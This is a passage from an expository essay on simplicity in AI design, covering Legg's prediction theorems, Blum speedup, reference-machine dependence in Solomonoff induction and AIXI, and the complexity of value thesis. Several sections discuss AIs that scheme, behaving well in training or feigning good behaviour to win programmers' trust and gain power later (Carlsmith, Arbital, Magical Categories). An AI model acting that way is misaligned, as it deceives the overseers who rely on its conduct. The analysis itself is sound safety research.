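Legg's construction also gives a short proof that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. If one could, the construction would produce a computable sequence that the method mispredicts at every step, which would contradict the guarantee in Solomonoff's theory that it learns all computable sequences. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) later concluded that no general learning algorithm can be both implementable and powerful enough to learn all computable data.

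Universal prediction becomes possible again if the predictor doesn't have to be fully computable. In *Universal probability-free prediction*, Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) studied systems that only have to eventually list every series of observations they prohibit. One such system is at least as precise as any other if it is allowed to make more errors by a constant factor. Vovk and Pavlovic note that requiring full computability rules out universal systems of this kind, except in trivial cases.

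### A predictor of nearly the minimum size

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than his theorem's minimum is enough. For any n, some predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits learns to predict every sequence of complexity at most n. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits plus a constant.

Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. The predictor has h built in. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k output bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, every program that eventually stops does so before printing k + 1 bits, so only the programs that print forever remain. They produce finitely many sequences, so the data eventually rule out all but the right one.

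The number h accounts for nearly all of this predictor's length. It is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, so writing it down takes about n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to mark where it ends. The predictor uses h to determine how long to wait, which it could not compute from n alone. h contains no facts about any particular sequence. So at least in this construction, the required complexity is information about which programs run forever.

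### A limit on proof

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg found such statements about prediction. For any such system there is a number m such that, for every n above m, nobody can use the system to prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity at most n, even though infinitely many programs do.

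The proof uses a program that searches all possible proofs in order for one showing that some program p learns all sequences of complexity up to n, and prints p if it finds one. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to specify n. Since it prints p, the complexity of p can be at most about log n plus a constant. But by Legg's theorem, K(p) must exceed n − c. For large n, both bounds cannot hold, so the search never succeeds. For reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, Legg estimated that m, the value of n above which no such proof exists, is on the order of 1,000 bits, or only 125 bytes.

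Legg concluded that the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. That would weaken the hope for "math first" AI, which people understand before they build it. But his argument covers only properties that force a program to be complex. Some very short programs can be proven never to open a valve while a tank is full, such as one that never opens the valve at all. For this property, the proof search in Legg's argument would find a short program, and no contradiction would follow. Legg's theorem therefore does not rule out proving that a useful controller has the property, though the proof may still be hard.

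### Which sequences need a complex predictor

The theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor can still be much simpler than a particular sequence it learns. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, and Legg points out that the part before the 0s can be arbitrarily complex. A more useful example is a sequence that repeats one block forever. If the block records a million coin tosses, the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits. Yet a program of a few lines can learn it by looking for the shortest repeating block that fits the data. The program makes many mistakes at first, but after it has seen the block a few times, it has copied the million bits from the data and makes no more mistakes.

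Some individual sequences do require a complex predictor. To prove this, Legg used a much larger version of the combined predictor above. It includes every predictor shorter than n bits and follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes. The sequence that defeats this combination also makes each of its members err infinitely often, so no predictor shorter than n bits learns it. The sequence has a complexity of only about n.

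But these sequences are extraordinarily slow to generate. Legg proved that one fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After n bits, this predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches the data, and predicts the next bit using the first of them in a fixed order. No computer could ever carry out 2ⁿ steps for n = 300, because 2³⁰⁰ is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So for any sequence of bits that a real computer could go on producing, some short predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

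This short predictor does not contradict the theorem. Like every predictor, it is wrong at every step on the sequence that reverses its guesses. That sequence has a short program, but each bit takes longer to compute than the predictor allows for. The short predictor is also useless in practice, since after 100 bits it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each.

A theorem about realistic learners would therefore have to limit their computing time. Legg noted that his construction also works with a time limit, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. A predictor with a fixed time limit fails on some sequence that takes only a little more time to generate. This shows that general learners need a lot of computation, but unlike the original result, it doesn't show that their programs must be long. He thought a useful analysis would have to restrict both the sequences and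 the predictors and measure how fast the predictors learn, which he called a much more difficult problem.

### Simple source code and complex trained systems

What Legg's result implies for an AI system depends on which part of the system is taken as the predictor. Suppose it is a learning algorithm that retrains a network from scratch on the bits so far before each guess. Those bits are input, so they do not count towards the algorithm's length. The 600 lines of nanoGPT take up perhaps 200,000 bits, excluding the software libraries they call. A learner made from this code must fail on some sequence with a complexity of not much more than 200,000 bits. Generating that sequence would require retraining the network for each new bit and writing down the opposite of its guess, so nobody would come across it by accident.

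If developers train a network on other data before using it to predict a new sequence, the learned weights are part of the predictor. A short learning algorithm can therefore produce a predictor as large as Kimi K2 by taking in outside data. Legg's theorem allows this, so it does not rule out simple source code. Its proof also does not address how readable a program is, so the theorem does not explain why trained networks are opaque, though people sometimes cite it for that.

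Extra complexity also does not guarantee extra ability. Yudkowsky made this point in *Complexity and Intelligence* about a similar theorem on the halting problem, the task of telling whether a program will ever stop. A program that solves the problem for all programs up to size N must itself have a size of about N. Yudkowsky noted that adding random bits to a program makes it more complex but no better at mathematics, in reply to people who inferred from the theorem that an AI must take in complexity from outside to improve. The theorem limits what a program of a given size can do, and most programs fall far short of that limit. He said he would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50.

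A program can also gain ability without gaining Kolmogorov complexity, as AlphaGo Zero did. Yudkowsky's own example was an imaginary program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winning organism may have an intricate body, but it has no more Kolmogorov complexity than the program's code.

### Blum's speedup theorem

A designer usually wants a program that is fast as well as short, but for some problems no fastest program exists. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 for any measure of resource use, such as running time or memory, that meets two conditions. The amount a program uses on an input must be defined if and only if the program halts on that input, and an algorithm must be able to check whether a given run uses a given amount.

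Blum's speedup theorem states that for any speedup a program can calculate, there is a problem for which every program that solves it can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that amount on all but finitely many inputs. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on a computational complexity blog, gives the example of a problem where any program that takes t(n) steps can be replaced by one that takes only log t(n). If the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some input, a second might take 1,000 and a third about 10. There is always a faster program, but no single input can be sped up forever, because each new program can have its own finite list of exceptions.

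There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so an endless series of different programs must contain longer and longer ones. Helm and Young (1971) proved in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups* that, for some functions, a much faster program must also be much longer, and the necessary increase in length outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. An engineer who insisted on a short program for one of these functions would lose a great deal of speed.

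Mathematicians construct such functions specially to prove the theorem, and Blum also showed that other problems allow hardly any speedup. But matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time, behaves similarly. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81. A commenter on *Favorite Theorems* pointed out that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved that no single method of Strassen's type reaches the best possible exponent.

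Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, showed that one short program can nevertheless be nearly as fast as any program that people could prove correct. It divides its time between three tasks:

- A tenth of the time goes to listing all possible proofs and looking for one which shows that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit.
- Another tenth goes to calculating these time limits for the input at hand and noting which program has the lowest.
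- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, until one finishes.

Hutter's program takes at most five times the proven time limit of the best program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to calculate that limit, plus another constant. Blum's theorem does not contradict this bound, because Hutter's program ignores any program without a proof. Hutter also showed that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest that provably compute it.

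The constants, however, make the program useless in practice. The additive constant doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof, so if the shortest proof takes 1,000 bits, the constant is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter's program is short and general, and it wins any comparison that ignores constants, but on every problem people care about it would be slower than an ordinary program written for that problem.

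### From the theorems to practical designs

Solomonoff's and Hutter's definitions can guide the design of actual programs. Hutter describes a program based on AIXI that replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues argue that a large language model trained to predict internet text can count as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's ideal within limited resources. Following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning on top of the predictor.

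Genewein and colleagues call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show an engineer how to build a modern engine. The comparison suggests that the theory is useful for ruling out impossible designs. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of every heat engine, so engineers can dismiss any proposal that exceeds the limit. Similarly, Legg's theorem shows that no short program can learn every sequence up to a high complexity, so researchers can reject a claim to have written one without testing the program.

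The theorems are much less help in choosing between two designs that might both work. Most of them hold only up to a constant, which depends on the reference machine and can be larger than the difference between the designs. If one learning algorithm has 600 lines and another has 6,000, none of these theorems predicts which will learn more from a year of training on the same chips, so developers have to train both to find out.

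## Simple for the problem and simple to a human mind

People judge simplicity with brains that work rather like reference machines, with some concepts ready for use and others missing. A design that uses familiar concepts takes few words to describe, even if a computer would need a long program to carry it out. Another design may be as short as its problem allows and still seem complicated, because people first have to learn its concepts.

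### Thor and Maxwell's equations

Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* compares two explanations of lightning. The Norse explained it with Thor, a powerful being who got angry and threw a bolt. Physicists use Maxwell's equations, which describe how electric and magnetic fields change. Anyone can follow the story about Thor, but people need calculus to understand Maxwell's equations.

Yudkowsky argues that Thor only seems simple, because listeners already know what anger is and do not see the brain circuitry that produces it. A computer starts without that knowledge. To simulate Maxwell's equations, a program can divide space into a grid and repeatedly update the electric field at each point from nearby magnetic values, and the magnetic field from nearby electric ones. Kane Yee published this method in 1966, and a basic version takes a few dozen lines of code. To simulate Thor, a program would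 need a mind with emotions. Language models can now write speeches for Thor, but the ones that do it well take up many gigabytes.

A short label, such as the letter G in Einstein's equation, does not make an explanation simpler. The novelist Robert Heinlein joked that the simplest explanation is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it, but "witch" stands for extraordinary claims.

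Minimum Message Length is a method that can expose empty explanations. A sender describes a code and then sends the data in that code, and the best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest. If the data are a long run of 010101…, a sender who says a witch produced it still has to send every digit, while a sender who gives the rule "repeat 01" does not. Memorising the data doesn't help either. If six coin tosses come up HTTHHT, the theory that someone fixed the coin to give exactly this result makes the data 64 times as probable as a fair coin does. But specifying the result takes six bits, which lowers the theory's prior probability by a factor of 2⁶ = 64 and cancels the gain.

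How much complexity an explanation adds also depends on what the listener already accepts. If someone says that a neighbour called Bob broke a window, nobody objects that Bob's brain is too complex, because the listener already believes in people. An explanation involving Thor adds more complexity because his powers would require new physics.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in language A, and K_B(x) the length in language B. Anyone with a program in A can run it in B by putting an interpreter for A in front of it. If this interpreter takes c bits, then K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c. An interpreter for B written in A gives a similar limit in the other direction. Importantly, c is the same for every x.

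Suppose two designs take 10,000 and 12,000 bits in language A, and an interpreter costs 5,000 bits each way.

| | Length in A | Shortest possible length in B | Longest possible length in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Design 2 | 12,000 | 7,000 | 17,000 |

Design 1 is simpler in A but could take 15,000 bits in B, while design 2 takes 7,000. This could happen if B has a built-in command for something design 2 needs and lacks a command that design 1 uses. Switching from A to B can lengthen design 1's description by up to 5,000 bits and shorten design 2's by up to 5,000, so the theorem guarantees the same order in both languages only if the gap in A is more than 10,000 bits.

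Interpreters for widely used programming languages are much bigger than 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes. If the interpreter in each direction were one megabyte, the gap would have to exceed 16 million bits, or 80 times the length of nanoGPT. These are worst cases. Two languages made for similar purposes may well rank most programs alike, but the theorem does not guarantee this for programs of ordinary size.

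Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often answer that the constant stops mattering as the data grow. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences, and they suggest making any sequence long by putting everything already known in front of the new data. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) points out that this depends on choosing the machines before the sequence. If one fixes two machines and then lets a sequence grow, the two complexities per bit converge. But if one fixes the sequence first, one can choose machines that make the complexities differ by any amount. An engineer comparing two finished designs is in the second position, since the designs will not grow until the constant becomes negligible.

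The choice of language also changes the forecasts of a predictor that favours simplicity. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a run of ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. But someone could design a language in which "ten 0s, then 1s" is a single command and endless 0s take extra code. A predictor based on this language would predict a 1 next. Neth calls machines that use such languages "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things observed so far and blue things not yet observed.

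Neth accepts that ideal Solomonoff predictors with different languages eventually agree, but no computer can run them. Computable approximations do not always converge. So a defender of Solomonoff prediction cannot claim both that the choice of language stops mattering and that a real computer can use it.

### A bad reference machine for AIXI

A predictor with a badly chosen language makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it receives the next bit regardless of what it predicted. But AIXI's actions determine what evidence it gets. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI therefore cannot have an invariance theorem, and constructed reference machines that ruin its behaviour.

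One of these machines makes AIXI indifferent to everything it does. Suppose an agent lives for one cycle and chooses between left and right. The machine reads an extra bit at the start of each program. A 0 leaves the agent's choice unchanged, and a 1 swaps left and right. Every program has two versions of equal length and therefore equal weight. If one version rewards left, the other rewards right, so both choices have the same expected reward. For an agent that lives for m cycles, the machine reads m extra bits, and every course of action has the same expected reward.

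Another machine makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing. It assigns a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell and the resulting set of weights the dogmatic prior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the parameter ε is set to 0.01, the hell world has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.99. An agent that departs from the policy can then expect an average reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, so it stays with the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from staying. The hell world looks exactly like the normal one until the agent departs, so an agent that stays never gets evidence against it.

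If the fixed policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, although tossing a coin would get half right. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because threats about later rewards cannot deter it.

This can happen even when the constant is small. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the translator consists mainly of an interpreter and a description of the policy, and that description is short if the policy is to do nothing.

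Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by the same weighted average reward that AIXI maximises. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI's intelligence is relative to the reference machine. With a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

Calling these machines unnatural does not solve the problem without a definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he needed does not exist. One could allow only machines with short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

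Extra exploration helps the agent overcome a bad start, but it requires taking actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* proposed a long learning phase in which operators override the agent's controls and make it try different actions. This could correct the agent's fear of hell, but the operators would have to decide which actions are safe to try.

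Researchers can get stuck in a similar way. If they build only the designs that seem simple to them, they will learn little about other designs and may never see the evidence against their idea of what is simple.

### What is simple for a neural network

Some rules that are simple to write in Python are hard for neural networks to learn. One example is checking whether a 100-bit string has an odd number of 1s in 50 chosen positions. A programmer can write this in a line or two, but networks trained in the usual way almost never learn it from examples. Changing any one of the 50 bits reverses the answer, so a network that has found only some of the positions does no better than guessing. Conversely, networks easily learn to recognise cats in photographs, but nobody knows how to write a short program for this by hand.

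The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what "simple" means for trained systems in *Scheming AIs* (2023). By a schemer he means an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Some researchers argue that training favours simple goals. Since a great many goals could motivate scheming, they expect the simplest available goal to be one of them. Carlsmith separates several meanings of "simple" in these arguments:

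- Re-writing simplicity is about how short a program would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Hubinger uses this meaning.
- Parameter simplicity is about how few of the network's own learned numbers the algorithm uses.
- Trivial simplicity just means that a hypothesis was more probable to begin with. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

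Carlsmith does not want to assume that all measures of simplicity track one objective property, although he has the impression that they often agree. He mostly uses parameter simplicity, because it is clear why training would favour it. A network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others.

He then estimates how many parameters a simple goal could save. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving out the concept of honesty would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

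Even this estimate is probably too high. A capable schemer would need to understand honesty anyway, so the estimate should count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. Carlsmith imagines the concepts in a numbered list, with the goal specified by a concept's number. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts, a number takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most 50 parameters compared with an average one, or one part in 20 billion of the network.

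Carlsmith warns against relying on this picture, since nobody knows whether networks store goals this way. A preference for simplicity could also matter more than these fractions suggest if nothing else favoured one goal over another. But then, if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training might produce an AI with that goal even if its tasks had nothing to do with hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

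The same goal can therefore be very complex for a program that starts from nothing and simple for a network that has already learned the concept, just as Bob is a simple explanation for someone who already believes in people. Anyone who argues that training will favour one goal over another needs to say which of these two kinds of complexity they mean.

### Bennett on weakness

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett claims that simplicity does not cause good generalisation, meaning success on cases a learner has not seen. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), he argues that a learner should instead choose the rule that constrains the world least, which he calls the weakest rule.

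He defines a vocabulary as a set of facts that a system can express, and a statement as a combination of these facts that can all be true together. A statement's completions are the statement itself and any other statement that contains all of its facts. Its weakness is the number of completions it has. A statement is simpler when it lists fewer facts.

A vocabulary might contain five facts about an animal: it is a jellyfish, it is warm-blooded, it has a backbone, it can fly, and it has fur. No jellyfish has any of the other four properties, so the only completion of "it is a jellyfish" is the statement itself, which gives it a weakness of 1. The statement "it is warm-blooded and has a backbone" has a weakness of 4, because one can add flight, fur, both (as in a bat) or neither. The jellyfish statement is simpler, since it lists one fact instead of two, but the other is weaker.

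A learner would compare only rules that fit the examples it has seen. Bennett argues that a weaker rule is correct for more tasks, so if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest rule that fits is the most likely to generalise. Bennett (2023) had set out the proofs earlier, along with experiments in which choosing weak rules over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500%.

Bennett then asks why simple rules usually do well in practice. If a vocabulary contained every possible fact, it would have a single fact equivalent to each combination of facts, so every rule could be one fact long. Rules would still differ in weakness. A limited vocabulary can give short forms to weak rules, and simplicity then correlates with good generalisation without causing it. Similarly, he notes, people who travel in ambulances are more likely to die because they are badly injured. Bennett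 thinks evolution and human engineers both favour versatile vocabularies, which tend to express weak rules briefly.

Weakness also depends on the vocabulary. If we add three facts to the example (the animal has no brain, it has stinging cells, and it makes its own light), a jellyfish can have any combination of them, so "it is a jellyfish" now has 2³ = 8 completions. No warm-blooded animal with a backbone has any of them, so the other statement still has 4. This reverses which statement is weaker, much as changing the programming language can reverse which program is shorter. Bennett can reply that when the vocabulary contains every fact, weakness still distinguishes rules and simplicity does not. But nobody can list every fact, so anyone measuring weakness in practice has to choose a vocabulary.

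The best reply to his assumption that all tasks are equally likely comes from older work on the "no free lunch" theorems. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) considered the 2¹²⁸ rules that give a yes or no answer for each of the 128 strings of seven bits. If all these rules are equally likely, a learner that prefers simple ones does no better than guessing on new strings, but it can do much better if the true rule is less complex than the maximum.

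Bennett defines tasks differently, so weak rules can win even when all of his tasks are equally likely. But his result still depends on that assumption, and the tasks people give to learning systems are not a random sample. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, a 1996 paper by Geoffrey Webb, makes this point even though Webb was arguing against the razor. People define real learning tasks with learning systems in mind. If these tasks tend to have simple answers in the languages people use, preferring simple answers will help. But the theorem in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* guarantees only an advantage that may be small, even if Solomonoff's weights describe the problems exactly.

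A stable correlation may be enough for choosing a design. A hospital can use ambulance arrivals to predict deaths until the city changes its rules about who gets an ambulance. Similarly, if Bennett is right, people can trust simplicity where their concepts developed through problems like the one at hand, but they should trust it less for an AI that works in a very different vocabulary.

### Measuring the complexity that a problem requires

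A measure of simplicity that depended only on the problem would help. Kolmogorov complexity comes close, since it depends only on the problem and the choice of programming language, but no program can compute it. Suppose a program of 100,000 bits could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be little more than 100,000 bits long, but it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

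A design can be shown to be needlessly complicated by producing a shorter one that does the same job. It is much harder to show that no shorter design exists, and for most objects there is no general way to do it, so people who think the complexity is essential usually can't prove it. Failing to find a simpler design is only weak evidence that none exists, especially if few people have looked.

Some problems do allow a lower limit on program length. If a system must reproduce 1,000 independent yes-or-no decisions that follow no pattern, the counting argument for coin tosses applies, so almost every such set needs a program of about 1,000 bits or more. The income tax program is partly like this, because legislators could have chosen many of its numbers differently.

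Statisticians replace the shortest possible program for the data with the shortest description of the data in a code they choose. For example, recording 1,000 coin tosses takes 1,000 bits under the theory that the coin is fair. If 700 of the tosses are heads, a theory that gives heads a probability of 0.7 takes about 881 bits, plus about 5 to state the probability, which saves over 100 bits. Legg notes that Minimum Message Length and the similar Minimum Description Length principle can be considered computable approximations to Solomonoff induction. But their power depends on the codes people use.

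Sterkenburg doubts that it helps to call computable prediction methods approximations to Solomonoff's ideal, because one can make any such method an approximation by choosing a suitable reference machine and time limit. Any such method also prefers short descriptions in some code, so the advice to prefer simple explanations is empty until someone specifies the code, and that choice needs its own defence. Sterkenburg had already argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that Solomonoff's theory does not justify Occam's razor, and that it mainly assumes the world follows patterns a computer can calculate.

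A code can still give a guarantee if people fix it before they see the data. Fewer than 2²¹ rules, about 2.1 million, have descriptions of at most 20 bits. A rule that is wrong at least 5% of the time passes 500 independent tests with probability at most 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. The chance that at least one such bad rule among the 2.1 million passes is therefore below 1 in 60,000. If one of these short rules passes every test, people can be fairly confident in it for new cases of the same kind.

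This guarantee holds for any list of that size, even one full of rules that look absurd to people. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who objected that it takes "good fortune" for a list chosen in advance to contain a rule that fits. People's concepts may make the list more likely to contain such a rule for familiar problems, but the calculation gives no reason to expect one for unfamiliar problems.

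Developers who want to compare AI designs by length can likewise agree on a language before anyone submits a design. They can then repeat the comparison in a few other reasonable languages and ignore any difference in length that reverses from one language to another. If they choose the language afterwards, they can make any design the shortest by choosing a language that has a one-word command for it.

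## Whether an AI's goals can be stated simply

An AI with a short learning algorithm still needs a goal, and the goal may take far longer to write down than the algorithm. According to the complexity of value thesis, an AI will not act acceptably if its goal consists of a small amount of data or code and people give it no further information. If that is right, a design that looks simple because its goal is "make people happy" leaves most of the goal unspecified.

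### The complexity of value thesis

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article from a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in AI safety, limits the thesis in two ways. First, the thesis covers only goals that programmers write directly into the system, not what Arbital calls "meta" solutions, in which the AI asks people questions or models their wishes. Second, it considers only methods that are practical and morally acceptable. A very short program might find human values by re-running evolution and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. This would give human values a low Kolmogorov complexity, but it does not count against the thesis because nobody could run the program and running it would be an atrocity.

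The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, justice and adventure. Giving an AI the single goal of maximising happiness may not protect the other things on the list. Freedom tends to make people happier, so a weak AI with this goal might give people more freedom. A powerful one could produce more happiness by making a vast number of brains and setting them all to maximum happiness.

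Arbital derives the thesis from three claims:

- Intrinsic complexity: human values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates.
- Incompressibility: attempts to reduce these facts to one elegant principle fail, and no simple instruction happens to produce valuable outcomes either.
- Fragility: if a complete description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI that has only 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it.

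An imaginary conversation illustrates intrinsic complexity. A programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and the AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The programmer corrects it, and it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After another correction, it suggests a person in a perfect simulation. The programmer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers contains something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

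The support for the claim that human values are incompressible is weaker. Arbital uses a counting argument, which shows that hardly any 1,000-byte strings can be shortened even to 990 bytes. But that argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values weren't, so they might still have a short description, as the digits of π do. Arbital also cites failed reductions, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, but concedes that no single demonstration rules out every such attempt.

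How fragile value is depends on which bytes are missing. In Arbital's example, the AI knows everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. Everything else on Frankena's list depends on that item. An AI missing only the bytes for adventure might still produce a future most people would be glad to live in. Anyone who relies on fragility therefore needs a reason to think developers will get the critical items wrong.

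Arbital also contrasts values with knowledge. Evolution selected people for solving problems such as finding fruit and spotting rivals, yet their descendants worked out general relativity. They could do this because finding the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in three kinds of situation may behave badly in a fourth. Arbital concludes that people should be suspicious of an AI that gives correct moral answers nobody taught it, because it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

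### Magical Categories

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn their goal from examples. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any person does, and that tiny pictures of smiles would not fool it.

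Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that training examples alone do not determine a category. It illustrates this with a story about the US Army that Yudkowsky could never trace to a source and that may not be true. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

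A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images. A category either includes or excludes each image, so the number of possible categories is 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Any realistic set of labelled images covers only a tiny fraction of the total, and the learner's own preferences among categories determine how it classifies the rest.

Suppose an AI's training data contain three human smiles labelled positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled negative. Both "a person's smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these labels. The two categories give different labels only when the AI encounters a molecular smiley face, and the training data don't show which category the programmers meant. A learner that favours short rules could easily choose the wrong one, because a curved line has a shorter description than a smile on a living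 person.

*Magical Categories* attributes Hibbard's confidence to two mistakes. First, he underestimated the complexity of concepts that people use because they care about the things those concepts cover. When people meet a new borderline case, they settle it by moral reasoning they hardly notice. For example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether doctors may switch off a brain-damaged patient's life support, because nobody in ancient Greece faced that question. Second, he assumed that a category that seemed stupid to him would also seem stupid to a superintelligence.

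Today's image models easily distinguish a person from a drawing of a smiley face, so Hibbard was largely right about recognition. But Yudkowsky also argues in his essay that even if the AI learned exactly which faces Hibbard would call smiling, it would still have the wrong goal. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A commenter added that a weak AI that understood its situation might behave well mainly to win its programmers' trust.

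### Whether all the complexity matters

Some people doubt that an AI's goal has to include the complexity of human preferences. In one LessWrong debate, a sceptic pointed out that people would not endorse much of what they do. A person with Tourette syndrome may curse at random, and a gambler may be addicted to one particular game, but neither would want an AI to preserve these details. Boredom is a less clear case. People sometimes wish they didn't get bored, and on reflection they might not count boredom among their values.

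A defender of the thesis asked whether the sceptic would also give up sympathy for other people, or the wish not to be manipulated by an outside power. The sceptic was unsure about both. The defender then noticed that the outcome of such reflection depends on where it starts. Someone who distrusts simplification would begin by protecting complex values, and someone who likes it would begin by weakening them. The two could reflect carefully and still end up with different values, so reflection may not settle how complex human values are.

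Another participant argued that even utilitarianism, one of the simplest moral theories, is not simple enough to program. A utilitarian has to decide whether to maximise total or average welfare, how to compare infinitely large worlds, and what counts as pleasure in a machine. If a program stores its pleasure as a number, does storing a number ten times larger make the pleasure ten times as valuable? In about 60 years of work, utilitarians had not produced a version precise enough to code. The sceptic replied that until recently few of them had any reason to try.

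The sceptic's position allows that there may be a simple answer, which people could find in a few decades and then write into an AI. That possibility is little help to someone building an AI before then. Developers who think the right goal might be simple but don't know what it is can't write it down, so they have to build a system that copes with their uncertainty.

### Pointing to values instead of writing them down

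A developer can also avoid the problem with a short instruction that refers to something complex. In its technical agenda, MIRI compared this to a program that learns to recognise cats from examples, and proposed that AI systems should learn human values in a similar way. Another Arbital article suggested that a rule for learning values might be much less complex than the values themselves, but noted that by 2017 every formal proposal had quickly failed.

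One commenter on *Complexity of value* thought the thesis was almost irrelevant to policy, because developers would need a system that accepts corrections whether human values are fairly complex or extremely complex. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact definition of diamond. The reply was that the difficulty also affects modest tasks. For example, an AI told to paint all the cars pink must understand that its operators do not want a galaxy full of pink cars.

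GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave both sides something concrete to argue about. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that the model was evidence against part of MIRI's earlier position. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. In his reading, MIRI had expected two separate difficulties:

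1. Developers would struggle to obtain an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
2. They would also struggle to make an AI care about that function.

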